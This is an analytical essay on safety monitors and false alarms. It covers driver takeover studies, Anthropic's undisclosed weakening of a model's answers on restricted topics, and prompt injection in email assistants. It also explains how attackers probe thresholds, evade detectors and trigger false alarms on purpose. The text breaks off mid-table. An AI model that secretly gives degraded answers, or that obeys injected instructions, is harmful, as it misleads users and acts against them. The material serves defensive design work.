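In Harman's patent application, Kruthiveti Subrahmanyeswara Sai and colleagues suggest that a car could ask its user to classify a flagged sign. The strokes of colour that make the model read an "80" sign as "30" may be imperceptible to people, so a driver who looks at the sign will see "80".

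The car should prompt the driver to say whether the limit is 80 or 30, which the driver will answer correctly. If the prompt is instead about whether somebody has altered the sign, the driver will look, see nothing wrong and say no. The car may then treat the flag as a false alarm and use the wrong reading.

Drivers would have too little time to answer a question about a flagged sign. At 80 mph, a sign that is legible from 80 metres stays in view for about 2.2 seconds. In that time the monitor has to raise the flag, and the driver has to hear the question, find the sign and answer. In a simulator experiment reported in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025), drivers busy with a tablet took about 4.5 seconds to take over after a correct warning. Pressing a button may be quicker, but many drivers would still be answering after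 the sign had passed, without having looked at it. The car could show its picture of the sign on a screen, but the driver would then have to look away from the road.

A car that asks the driver to confirm the speed limit on a sign also needs a rule for when nobody answers. The answer may be wrong too, because a driver who is late has a reason to press "80" even if the sign shows a lower limit.

Asking the driver makes more sense when the car is parked, because the driver can then label stored pictures for later training. While the car is moving, it would do better to use a map and tell the driver what it did: "Speed limit sign unclear. Using 80 from the map."

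### Rare hazards and early warnings

Even a good collision warning system will give mostly false warnings, because real collisions are so rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this base-rate argument to cars and adds that experience with other technologies confirms that drivers dislike false warnings. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), recordings of ordinary driving have since confirmed that only a small proportion of warnings come before a near-collision.

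Designers can give drivers more time by warning them earlier, but then more of the predicted hazards will never occur. Song and Wolfe tested the effect of earlier warnings by showing short dashcam clips to 46 drivers aged 18 to 25, who pressed a key to say whether a hazard was on the left or the right. The drivers answered an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared when three beeps began half a second before it, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps began at the same moment as the hazard.

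The earlier beeps therefore saved about a fifth of a second, or 6 metres at 60 mph. They also reduced the accuracy of the answers by about 3 percentage points compared with no beeps. Every clip in this experiment contained a hazard, so the drivers never heard a false alarm. On the road, beeping that half-second earlier would also produce many false alarms.

Research on whether drivers tolerate false alarms is mixed. Song and Wolfe cite repeated findings that false alarms make people respond less, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. They also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even though more than 20% of the warnings were false.

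### Obeying an alarm and relying on its silence

People depend on an alarm in two ways. They can obey it when it sounds, which researchers call compliance, and they can turn their attention to something else while it is silent, which researchers call reliance.

In principle, false alarms should affect only how people respond when an alarm sounds, and missed problems should affect only how closely they keep watch while it is silent. If an alarm often sounds for nothing but never misses a real problem, people should check before acting on it but don't need to watch for problems while it is silent. If it often misses problems but never sounds falsely, they should act on it at once and keep watch the rest of the time.

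Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who had to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The students also had to press a key when the gauge left a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. One of these two alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

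| Alarm | Average response time, all trials | After a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

When the alarm with many misses did sound, students responded about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm. Students whose system gave false alarms agreed with 93% of the correct alarms but took four times as long to respond as the perfect-alarm group, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even after checking, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

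False alarms also made the students rely less on the alarm's silence, even though silence always meant that nothing was wrong. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, the average joystick error was 243 with the alarm that gave many false alarms, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect alarm or none. The students were apparently still watching the gauge when they had no need to. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system.

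They conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. The results support this for the gauge task, where the group with many false alarms was slower and less accurate than the group with many misses. The false-alarm group also had a higher average error on the joystick task (243 against 182), but that difference could be due to chance. The conclusion also depends on the consequences of a miss. In this experiment, missing a gauge failure led to a red screen and perhaps a smaller bonus, whereas failing to detect a pedestrian could kill someone.

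### The 70% figure

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and put the break-even point at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people generally did worse with the aid than without it. The two 60% alarms roughly fit this pattern. The students did clearly worse with the alarm that had many false alarms than with no alarm, while the one with many misses made no clear difference.

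The 70% figure is hard to apply to attacks. Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right. Problems are usually common in laboratory experiments, but attacks may be rare. If one road sign in a million has been altered, a monitor that never raises a flag is right 99.9999% of the time but misses every altered sign. In the earlier road sign example, the better monitor was right about 99.9% of the time, yet only one flag in 1,250 was correct.

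A designer should look separately at the share of flags that are correct, which determines whether users should act on a flag, and the share of unflagged inputs that are not attacks, which determines whether users can leave those inputs unchecked. When attacks are rare, the second share is almost always close to 100%, even with a poor monitor, so nearly all the difficulty is in getting users to act on flags.

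### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers get alerts when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five US facilities and classed 47% as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true ones, which suggests that controllers had not learned to ignore the alerts.

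The controllers often saw a conflict developing on their screens and acted before the alert sounded. The false alerts probably did so little damage because controllers could check them against the positions of the aircraft. The sample was also only five facilities, so a mild effect could have gone unnoticed.

Axelsson, writing about computer intrusions, expected most people to stop believing an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. Controllers kept responding when nearly half were false, which is still useful evidence against a simple rule for when people stop believing alarms. But controllers can check an alert more easily than a driver who is reading email or somebody who is warned about an altered sign. The driver has not been watching the road, and the person warned about the sign cannot see the alteration.

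Other counts of false alerts in air traffic control are higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisance alerts. The estimate was based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so a real alert that they ignored would tend to be counted as a nuisance. It therefore cannot show whether controllers were ignoring real alerts.

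*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports the most extreme figure. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African system had produced over 11 months, about one a day, and judged 313 of them false. The finding from the American facilities is not reassuring about a system like this, because only 47% of the alerts at those facilities were false.

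### False requests to take over

Recent driving studies contradict Dixon and colleagues on which error is worse. In Chen and Liu's study, 60 drivers aged 20 to 30 with no experience of automated driving each completed six 18-minute simulated drives. Each drive had 15 events, and the car classified 93%, 80% or 60% of them correctly. Its errors were false takeover requests in half the drives and missed obstacles in the other half.

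A miss made drivers 0.41 seconds slower at the next takeover, during which a car at the 70 km/h speed limit travels about 8 metres. After a false request, they were 0.14 seconds faster, but that difference could be due to chance. At lower reliability, drivers also trusted the car more when its errors were false requests than when they were misses.

The consequences of false alarms and misses probably explain much of the disagreement. After a false request on a wide, quiet road, these drivers had to steer for a few seconds, whereas a miss left them facing an obstacle without warning. In Dixon's experiment, each alarm led the students to check a gauge that took effort to read. The driving simulator also produced an event about once a minute, so drivers had little time to lose the habit of responding. A false request every few weeks, on a busy road, might affect them differently.

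The difference in takeover time between correct warnings and misses was largest when the car was most reliable (93%, or one error in 15 events) and the drivers were doing a search task on a tablet. They took 4.5 seconds to take over with a correct warning and 6.1 seconds with a miss. Drivers who see few errors have good reason to trust that no warning means no problem, so they are the least prepared when the car fails to give a needed warning.

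False alarms may do the most harm when they come first. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 people drove on a simulated motorway, and each received three in-car alerts to make way for an ambulance or police car. One of the three alerts was false. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

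| Order of alerts | Delay at first real alert | Delay at second real alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real, false, real | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |
| False, real, real | 8.5 s | 4.0 s |

Drivers whose first alert was false held up the next emergency vehicle about five times as long as drivers whose first alert was real. By the third alert, both groups had experienced one false and one real alert, and the difference had almost disappeared. The task was mild and drivers had about 18 seconds to do it, so these figures may not apply to an urgent takeover. The average delay was 3.4 seconds with spoken alerts and 5.4 seconds with written ones.

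Trust can recover from a single failure. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that trust dropped immediately after a failure of simulated automated driving and then recovered fully. But in Chen and Liu's experiment, the trust of drivers who had experienced several errors never returned to the level that drivers had with the most reliable car. Owners may therefore tolerate an occasional false request more readily than a series of them or one in their first week with the car.

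A car can also rely less on alarms by keeping drivers informed all the time. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays meant to help drivers anticipate trouble when the automation fails without warning. The displays seemed to affect takeovers indirectly, by improving drivers' awareness of the situation, though this is inferred from statistical models in one simulator study. The approach addresses a weakness that no threshold can fix, because an attack that raises no flag produces no takeover request. Only a driver who already understands the situation has much chance of noticing such an attack.

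### Alarms that make sense

Users forgive a false alarm more easily when its cause is obvious. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms that the driver cannot interpret from unnecessary alarms, which occur in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. A warning about a car that is already turning out of the way is an unnecessary alarm, because the driver can see what triggered it.

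Flags from an adversarial monitor will mostly belong to the first group. The sign looks normal to the driver, who cannot tell why the car has flagged it. A short explanation could help. The ambulance alert could add that the ambulance had taken another road, and the car could display a message that its camera and map gave different speed limits. Both explanations give the person a cause to consider, even if the alarm was unnecessary.

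Explanations matter even more in language model services, where the user usually cannot see what the provider has done. In June 2026 Anthropic tried giving no explanation for one kind of flag.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the model's visible notices did not cover requests about building frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5 would give worse answers to such requests, according to page 13 of the system card, the long safety document published with the model. The system card said the change "will not be visible to the user".

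DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* quotes the system card's list of methods: prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives; steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. The affected topics included the design of training pipelines, systems that spread training over many computers, and machine learning chips.

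Some press reports, including the Fortune article *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), described this as a silent switch to a weaker model. The quoted methods instead weaken Fable 5 itself, which affects how anyone could detect the change. The customer who discovered OpenAI's unannounced rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex found another model's name in his logs, but a log of model names would not show that a steering vector had been applied.

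Researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling" and wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile". Critics said academics testing the model could no longer be sure what they were measuring.

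Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, so notifying users would not address his objection. He argued that a company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier development, while everyone else keeps access.

Anthropic ended the secrecy on the evening of 10 June, a day after the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, that the API would return a reason for each refusal, and that users would see this every time. The company also apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

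Anthropic kept the restriction. It said its terms forbid using its models to build competing AI systems, and that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States, for example by optimising their own chips. It also said the vast majority of coding and machine learning work was unaffected. DeepLearning.AI still objected in an article, comparing the rule to Microsoft forbidding developers to build competing applications on Windows.

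### What silence is worth

In the statement Fortune quoted, Anthropic gave reasons for the restriction but none for hiding it. The usual argument for silence is that attackers who see a notice know immediately that the monitor caught their request, and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. Without a notice, they have to judge from the answer alone, and may spend weeks building on bad advice.

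How much silence slows an attacker depends on how much worse the answers get. Suppose the full model solves 80% of a set of restricted programming tasks and the degraded model solves 60%. An attacker who runs the finished code would need about 54 tasks to tell which model is answering, with a 5% chance of error either way. If the degraded model solves 75%, the attacker would need about 750 tasks. Slight degradation is therefore the hardest to detect, but it also withholds the least help from the attacker.

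A rival laboratory can afford to run 54 test tasks, and probably 750. It would also have known to test, because Anthropic had published the policy. The people most likely to be fooled were those who had not read the policy, which was on page 13 of a 319-page document, or who had no budget for tests. Not telling users would work better against casual attackers, but few of them design training systems for frontier models.

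Honest researchers lose a good deal when a safeguard degrades answers without notice. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are restricted, and hidden degradation lowers the pass rate on those tasks from 80% to 60%. The overall score falls from 80% to 78%, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the model or the safeguard caused the drop. If each flagged task carries a notice, testers can report results for flagged and unflagged tasks separately, as some did for Fable 5's visible fallbacks.

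Hidden degradation also makes users suspicious of ordinary errors. Suppose a model normally gives a poor answer 5% of the time, while the safeguard degrades one exchange in 1,000 and makes half of those answers poor. The safeguard then causes about 1% of all poor answers. A user who blames the safeguard for a poor answer will nearly always be wrong, but cannot rule it out. Lambert's complaint that he could not trust such a model is therefore reasonable even if its safeguard rarely acts.

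Users cannot appeal a flag they do not know about. On 10 June a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a notice that a weaker model would answer. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal response. The article does not say what changed, but a false alarm like this can embarrass a company into fixing it only if somebody can see it. If the answer had been weakened without a notice, the writer might have taken it for an ordinary one.

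The argument for silence is stronger when the provider has not changed the output. A provider that suspects an account of fraud may reasonably log the account's requests for a while without saying so, since the user still gets the service they asked for. It can also withhold the classifier's score and the triggering phrase, which help an attacker much more than knowing that a fallback occurred. But silence about a weakened answer misleads every honest user flagged by mistake, and Anthropic was right to give it up.

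### When the user is the victim

When the flagged input is a prompt injection, the user is the one who needs protecting. An assistant that reads a person's email may find a message with hidden instructions to forward invoices to a stranger. The attacker wrote those instructions, and the user may never have seen them. Showing the notice "Your request was flagged" would wrongly blame the user, and a provider that counted such flags towards restricting the account would punish the victim for receiving the email.

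The user can also tell the assistant whether they want the invoices forwarded, which it cannot be sure of on its own. Unlike the driver passing a sign, the user usually has time to answer, since an email can wait. A question about a specific action therefore meets all three needs: "An email from this sender tells me to forward three invoices to an outside address. Did you want that?"

Asking the user about every flag would be a mistake. If one input in a thousand were an attack, even the better of the two PIDS-Bench detectors would produce about 13 notices about harmless text for every correct one. Users would probably start to approve them without reading, which is worse than not asking, because the assistant will treat each approval as permission.

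The assistant could instead ignore instructions in the flagged text, finish the rest of the task and mention the text at the end. It would interrupt the user only before an action that the user had not clearly requested and could not easily undo, such as sending a file, paying a bill or deleting a folder. Interruptions would then depend on the harm an action could do, and a false alarm on a page that the assistant was only summarising would give the user just one extra line to read.

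If the assistant writes the notice after reading the hostile text, that text may influence the wording, for example by leading the assistant to describe the transfer as a routine security check. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore write the notice and take the recipient, file names and amount from the pending action. If the software includes the hidden passage, it should show the passage as plain text with no working links and label it as coming from the email.

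Here it makes sense to name the source of the flag, though a provider might prefer to hide it in a misuse case. The user needs to know which email or web page to avoid, and whether a colleague's account may be sending such messages. An attacker could also learn from the notice by opening an account and sending themselves the email. But hiding the source would leave the victim unable to respond, and the attacker could still see whether the assistant had obeyed.

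If the attack partly worked before the monitor flagged it, the system has to tell the user that in the notice. "We blocked a suspicious instruction" is dangerously incomplete if the assistant had already sent an invoice. The user needs a list of completed actions and a way to undo those that can be undone.

The absence of a warning can also mislead users. The existing detector in the PromptShield test missed most injection attacks at its default threshold, so an assistant that displayed "No threats found" on every unflagged page would encourage people to trust pages that may contain attacks. For the same reason, warnings should not be the only protection, and the check before irreversible actions should apply whether or not the monitor has flagged anything.

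### What to put in a notice

A useful explanatory notice covers what the monitor flagged, what changed, what the user can do, and how to contest the decision. These details differ between systems.

| | Switch to a weaker model | Hidden instructions in an email | Doubtful speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor flagged | The last message or an attached file, and the broad topic | A passage in an email from a named sender | The last speed limit sign |
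| What changed | Which model is answering, and for how long | The assistant ignored the passage; any actions already taken | The car is using the map's limit |
| What the user can do | Edit the message, switch back later or stop | Open the email, continue the task or cancel it | Set the speed by hand |
| How to contest it | Ask for a review, using a reference number | Mark the email as legitimate | Report the sign after the trip |

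The first line of the notice should not claim more than the flag supports. Most flags for rare attacks are false, so "This may relate to restricted biology" is more accurate than "You asked for dangerous information", and less insulting to a student with a toxicology question. Naming the broad topic reveals little, because providers already publish their lists of restricted topics.

The second line matters most to people checking their own work. A notice that disappears will not help a team that discovers a week later that part of its code is worse than the rest. A record of which model wrote the answer should stay with it. The same information should be in a machine-readable field for programs, since nobody may be watching the screen. If a switch lasts for a whole conversation, one notice and a permanent label are enough, because repeating the notice with each reply would only train people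 to ignore it.

A notice should offer only choices that work, so it should not suggest editing the message when a search result triggered the flag. A driver needs far fewer choices than someone at a desk. In a moving car, the notice should be short, preferably spoken, and limited to what the driver has to know now. The system can give the reference number after the car has stopped.

Along with a form for contesting a flag, the provider should give the user a reference number that a reviewer can use to find the input, the version of the monitor and the score, so that the user does not have to reconstruct the exchange. The provider should also state in the notice how long a review takes and what happens in the meantime. A provider that keeps no data can offer such a review only if the user agrees to send the exchange with the complaint.

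A provider can also learn about false alarms from appeals if it interprets them carefully. Suppose a service raises 10,000 flags, 200 users appeal and reviewers reverse 150 of the decisions. At least 1.5% of the flags were then false, but the 75% reversal rate can't be applied to all flags, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If the reviewers also read 200 flags picked at random, they can estimate the overall rate without depending on who chose to appeal.

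## Attackers who probe the threshold or set off the alarm

Some people who trigger flags are studying the monitor. If they learn what it catches, they can change their attacks until its measured catch rate is no longer accurate. A refusal or a sudden slowdown helps them by showing that an attempt has failed. Attackers can also set off false alarms on purpose to make the service useless or force it into its fallback.

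In the earlier road sign example, the better monitor caught 80% of altered signs and cut the loss per million signs from 10,000 units to about 3,000. If attackers find an alteration that it always misses, the loss rises to about 11,000 units, with 10,000 from missed signs and about 1,000 from false alarms. The operator would then be better off without the monitor, which reduces the loss only if it catches more than a tenth of attacks.

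### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, a smaller advantage than many researchers have assumed. Let ε be the largest change an attacker may make to an image, by some measure of distance. A classifier is robust at ε if it correctly labels every version of the image within that distance. A detector is robust at ε if it correctly labels the original and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within that distance.

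Anyone who has a detector that is robust at ε can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

1. Run the detector on the image, which may have been altered. If it raises no flag, keep its label.
2. If it raises a flag, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it does not flag, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the attacker moved the image by at most ε/2 and the detector does not flag the original. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector flags every misclassified image within that distance, so the unflagged image found by the search has the right label. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

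The search is too slow to be practical, but the proof can still be used to check published claims. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If a detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, it is therefore either a breakthrough or was not tested against strong enough attacks.

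The check subtracts the sum of the detector's false alarm rate, miss rate and ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector for small photographs had rates of at most 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a classifier that is right at least 56% of the time under attack. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was right 10% of the time at the same distance. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers much better than the best available. Most of their developers had tested them only on fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them.

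A claimed catch rate of 95% may therefore apply only to the attacks in the test. An AUROC alone, such as the 98 to 100% reported for neural fingerprinting, is not enough for Tramèr's check. The proof does not cover stickers and patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not behave like a distance. It also has little bearing on jailbreaks, since an attacker can reword a whole request.

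### Measuring the damage that stays hidden

If an attacker can stay below any threshold, the catch rate is zero at every setting and is no use for choosing one. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues measured damage instead. Their monitors predict each sensor reading from a model of the plant and score the gap between the prediction and the reading. The attacker controls a sensor or a pump, knows the model and the threshold, and always keeps the score just low enough to avoid an alarm.

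For each threshold, they plot the expected time between false alarms and the most that this attacker can shift an important quantity, such as the acidity of the water, per unit of time. A lower threshold limits the damage by forcing the attacker to stay closer to normal behaviour, but it also makes false alarms more frequent. The better of two monitors allows less damage for the same expected time between false alarms.

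The team tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant. A version of the cumulative sum test caught every attack in the first round. The adaptive attacker could still make the water acidic enough to damage the filters, which took less than three minutes with two of the plant models and more than five with the most detailed one. No model could prevent this indefinitely, but an operator can use the five-minute figure to decide how often to check the water by other means.

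In another experiment, the attacker made a tank's level sensor read too low, so water kept flowing in. The tank overflowed if the attacker could hide 0.3 metres of water. A test that judged each reading separately prevented the overflow only by raising a great many false alarms. The cumulative sum test prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. This estimate is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, with about three false alarms.

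An invented example shows why the running total does better. Suppose the monitor takes a reading every second and tolerates an error of 20 millimetres in each one. The attacker can hide 20 millimetres a second and reaches a total of 0.3 metres in 15 seconds. Now suppose the monitor adds up the errors, subtracts an allowance of 2 millimetres per reading, and raises a flag when the total passes 20. The attacker can hide 20 millimetres once, but then only 2 more each second, and needs about 140 seconds to reach 0.3 metres.

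A catch rate measured on fixed attacks cannot show this difference, because the attacks stay the same when the threshold moves. The damage plot uses a new attack for every threshold. It also expresses false alarms in hours or minutes, which an operator can compare directly with the staff available to handle them.

Designers could draw similar plots for other systems. For a car, one axis might show the largest speed error that an unflagged sign can cause. For a language model service, it might show the amount of harmful help an attacker can collect before the provider closes the account. Finding the worst attack is difficult. Urbina and colleagues had equations for the plant and the test, so they could calculate a strong attack for each threshold. With a large neural network, designers have to use the best attack their testers found, and one the testers missed may do more damage.

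### What each response gives away

An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need to know the threshold. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A real attacker may do better than this, since each response can guide the next attempt. According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal through the API usually includes the policy area that triggered it, such as cybersecurity or biology. Honest developers need that information to fix a problem, but an attacker can also use it to identify which classifier was triggered. The refusal does not include a score, which would be more dangerous because an attacker could use it to see whether an attempt had come closer to succeeding. Hiding the response altogether would mislead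 honest users, as Anthropic found with Fable 5's silent limits.

Carmakers have less control over probing. An attacker can buy a car and test altered signs on private land for months without the manufacturer knowing. An alteration that works may then fool every car with the same software.

### False alarms on purpose

Researchers showed in 2020 that projected images could make driver-assistance systems brake. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) made the safeguard model Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests.

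The false alarm rate on ordinary inputs doesn't measure the risk from deliberately triggered alarms. If 10,000 cars a day pass a sign and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, ten cars a day react. An object placed there to trigger the monitor could affect all 10,000. The attacker also chooses the location, so the harm from each false alarm can exceed the average. Phantom braking is already dangerous when it is accidental, and braking hard just after a blind bend is far more dangerous than braking on an empty road.

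Designers should therefore choose a fallback that is tolerable even if someone can trigger it at will. A map lookup or a small reduction in speed is tolerable, but a full stop in a traffic lane is not. The fallback also has to be at least as hard to attack as the main system. Otherwise, an attacker who can falsify the map could set off the alarm to make the car rely on the map instead of its camera.

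If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, Anthropic's API returns the refusal instead, so a flood of deliberate false alarms could leave a customer with no answers. Because the classifiers scan files and search results, the text that triggers them may come from someone other than the customer.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also makes it easier for an attacker to cause false alarms deliberately. A second check that uses different information helps with both problems, because the attacker then has to fool both checks.

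### Keeping the monitor out of reach

Kruthiveti Subrahmanyeswara Sai and colleagues give their monitor no interface outside the system and claim that attackers therefore cannot access it. This stops an attacker from reading the score or sending inputs directly to the monitor. But if the car alerts the driver whenever the monitor raises a flag, anyone in the car can observe the monitor's decisions. Their application describes how an attacker can build a substitute for a model using only its inputs and outputs, and an attacker might do the same with the monitor.

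The inventors also designed the monitor as a plug-in that fits many systems without modification. This makes it cheaper to deploy and update, but an attack that succeeds against one product could also work against others.

Secrecy takes some assurance away from honest users, because independent researchers cannot easily test a monitor they cannot reach, and buyers have to rely on the manufacturer's figures. A manufacturer could give outside testers access under contract and still keep the interface closed to everyone else. Its own tests should assume that the attacker knows how the monitor works, as Urbina and colleagues did.

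### Limiting attempts

In the table above, a limit of ten attempts reduces the attacker's chance of success to 1%. But a provider can usually count attempts only by account, and one attacker can use many accounts. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that three companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies were allegedly copying the model's abilities, not searching for a threshold, but an attacker with that many accounts could make 240,000 attempts under a limit of ten per account.

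Anthropic now counts a request against a customer's rate limit even if the refusal comes before any output, which it did not do in June 2026. The change slows down anyone who sends many prohibited requests, but an honest customer with a high false alarm rate also reaches the limit sooner.

### Judging the whole account

Patterns across many requests can reveal attacks that are not visible in any single request. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic describes classifiers that screen traffic in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreak attempts offline. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes one campaign of over 13 million exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax, using request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24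 hours.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data distillation campaigns collect by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and the amount of data left differs tenfold across that range. If the original campaign collected 16 million exchanges, a 90% reduction would leave 1.6 million and a 99% reduction would leave 160,000.

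Account-level judgments are riskier for honest users because a mistake can take away all their access. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a New York Times report, describes accounts that Anthropic closed without knowing whether the researchers meant harm. The researchers had worked on sensitive biology while trying to hide their location and purpose. Concealment is useful evidence because it is rarely accidental, but someone in a country where Claude is unavailable may hide their location simply to use it. Some of the requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, and blocking such a platform could cut off people who had concealed nothing.

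A provider can reduce this harm by starting with a milder response. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective from 12 November, allows the company to warn, throttle, limit or suspend suspected violators, as well as terminate their access. OpenAI's account-wide restrictions on Codex users showed that an early, broad response can interrupt a lot of other work. Anthropic also says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that it is factoring in account trust signals to reduce false alarms. This should help established customers, but new users will have had little chance to build trust.

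### Charging for refusals

In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests it refused before producing any output. By September, it was charging for these refusals in the three categories where it says false alarms are rarest.

| Category | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Frontier language model development | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
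| Other prohibited uses | No |

Anthropic says it charges for refused requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges the normal price, which removes a discount on failed attempts but adds no penalty. If a refused request costs one cent and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker would pay about $10 per success, which would not deter anyone looking for a single jailbreak. Unless they were using someone else's money, attackers who made millions of refused requests would pay tens of thousands of dollars.

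Charging only where false alarms are rare is fairer than charging for every refusal, but honest biologists may still pay often, because Anthropic probably doesn't count flags on their dual-use questions as false alarms. If the customer has set up a fallback, they pay for both the refusal and the fallback model's answer. For about an hour afterwards, the API tries to send requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, which limits repeated charges.

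Ordinary programming choices can also trigger a charge. Anthropic's page lists a "reasoning" field in a program's output as a common cause of refusals for attempting to extract the model's reasoning. At one cent per refusal, a program that sent 50,000 such requests overnight could cost its owner $500 and produce nothing. The same could happen if somebody else planted text that triggered a charged category. Anthropic could spare these customers and keep most of the deterrent by refunding the charge when a reviewer finds the flag was wrong, and by warning customers after their first few charged refusals.

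## Judging whether the whole system is safer

A monitor can catch most attacks, raise few false alarms and still make a system more dangerous. Its catch rate counts all errors equally, but many errors do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does, whereas missing a pedestrian can kill someone. The false alarm rate leaves out what happens after each flag, such as a crash caused by phantom braking. Finding out whether a monitor helps requires comparing what happens with and without it.

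### Hazard removed, hazard left and operation lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for this comparison. They give each prediction two scores. The safety return S adds up how safe the system is from that moment until the end of the run, and the mission return M adds up how much of its task it completes. Let f be the model alone, f+m the model with its monitor, and f* a perfect model. Over n test inputs,

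safety gain = (1/n) Σ [S(f+m) − S(f)]

residual hazard = (1/n) Σ [S(f*) − S(f+m)]

availability cost = (1/n) Σ [M(f) − M(f+m)]

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and it is negative if the monitor does more harm than good. Residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor, because S(f+m) cancels out. Availability cost is the useful operation lost by using the monitor.

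Many researchers use a simpler scoring, in which S is 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor doesn't flag the input, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 if the model is right and the monitor flags the input, and 1 otherwise. Safety gain then equals the catch rate times the share of predictions that are wrong, and availability cost equals the false alarm rate times the share that are right. This scoring is easy to compute, but it treats every error as equally dangerous and every intervention as safe.

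### Ten driving decisions

Suppose a car makes ten decisions, and a flag makes it slow down sharply. Hazards are scored from 0 (none) to 1 (a fatal crash), and all the figures are invented.

| Decision | Score | Hazard if the car carries on | Hazard if it slows | Operation lost by slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses a pedestrian | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model labels a tree as a street lamp | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
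| Model reads an altered sign as a higher limit | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model is right, with a lorry close behind | 0.65 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Model is right, on an empty road | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
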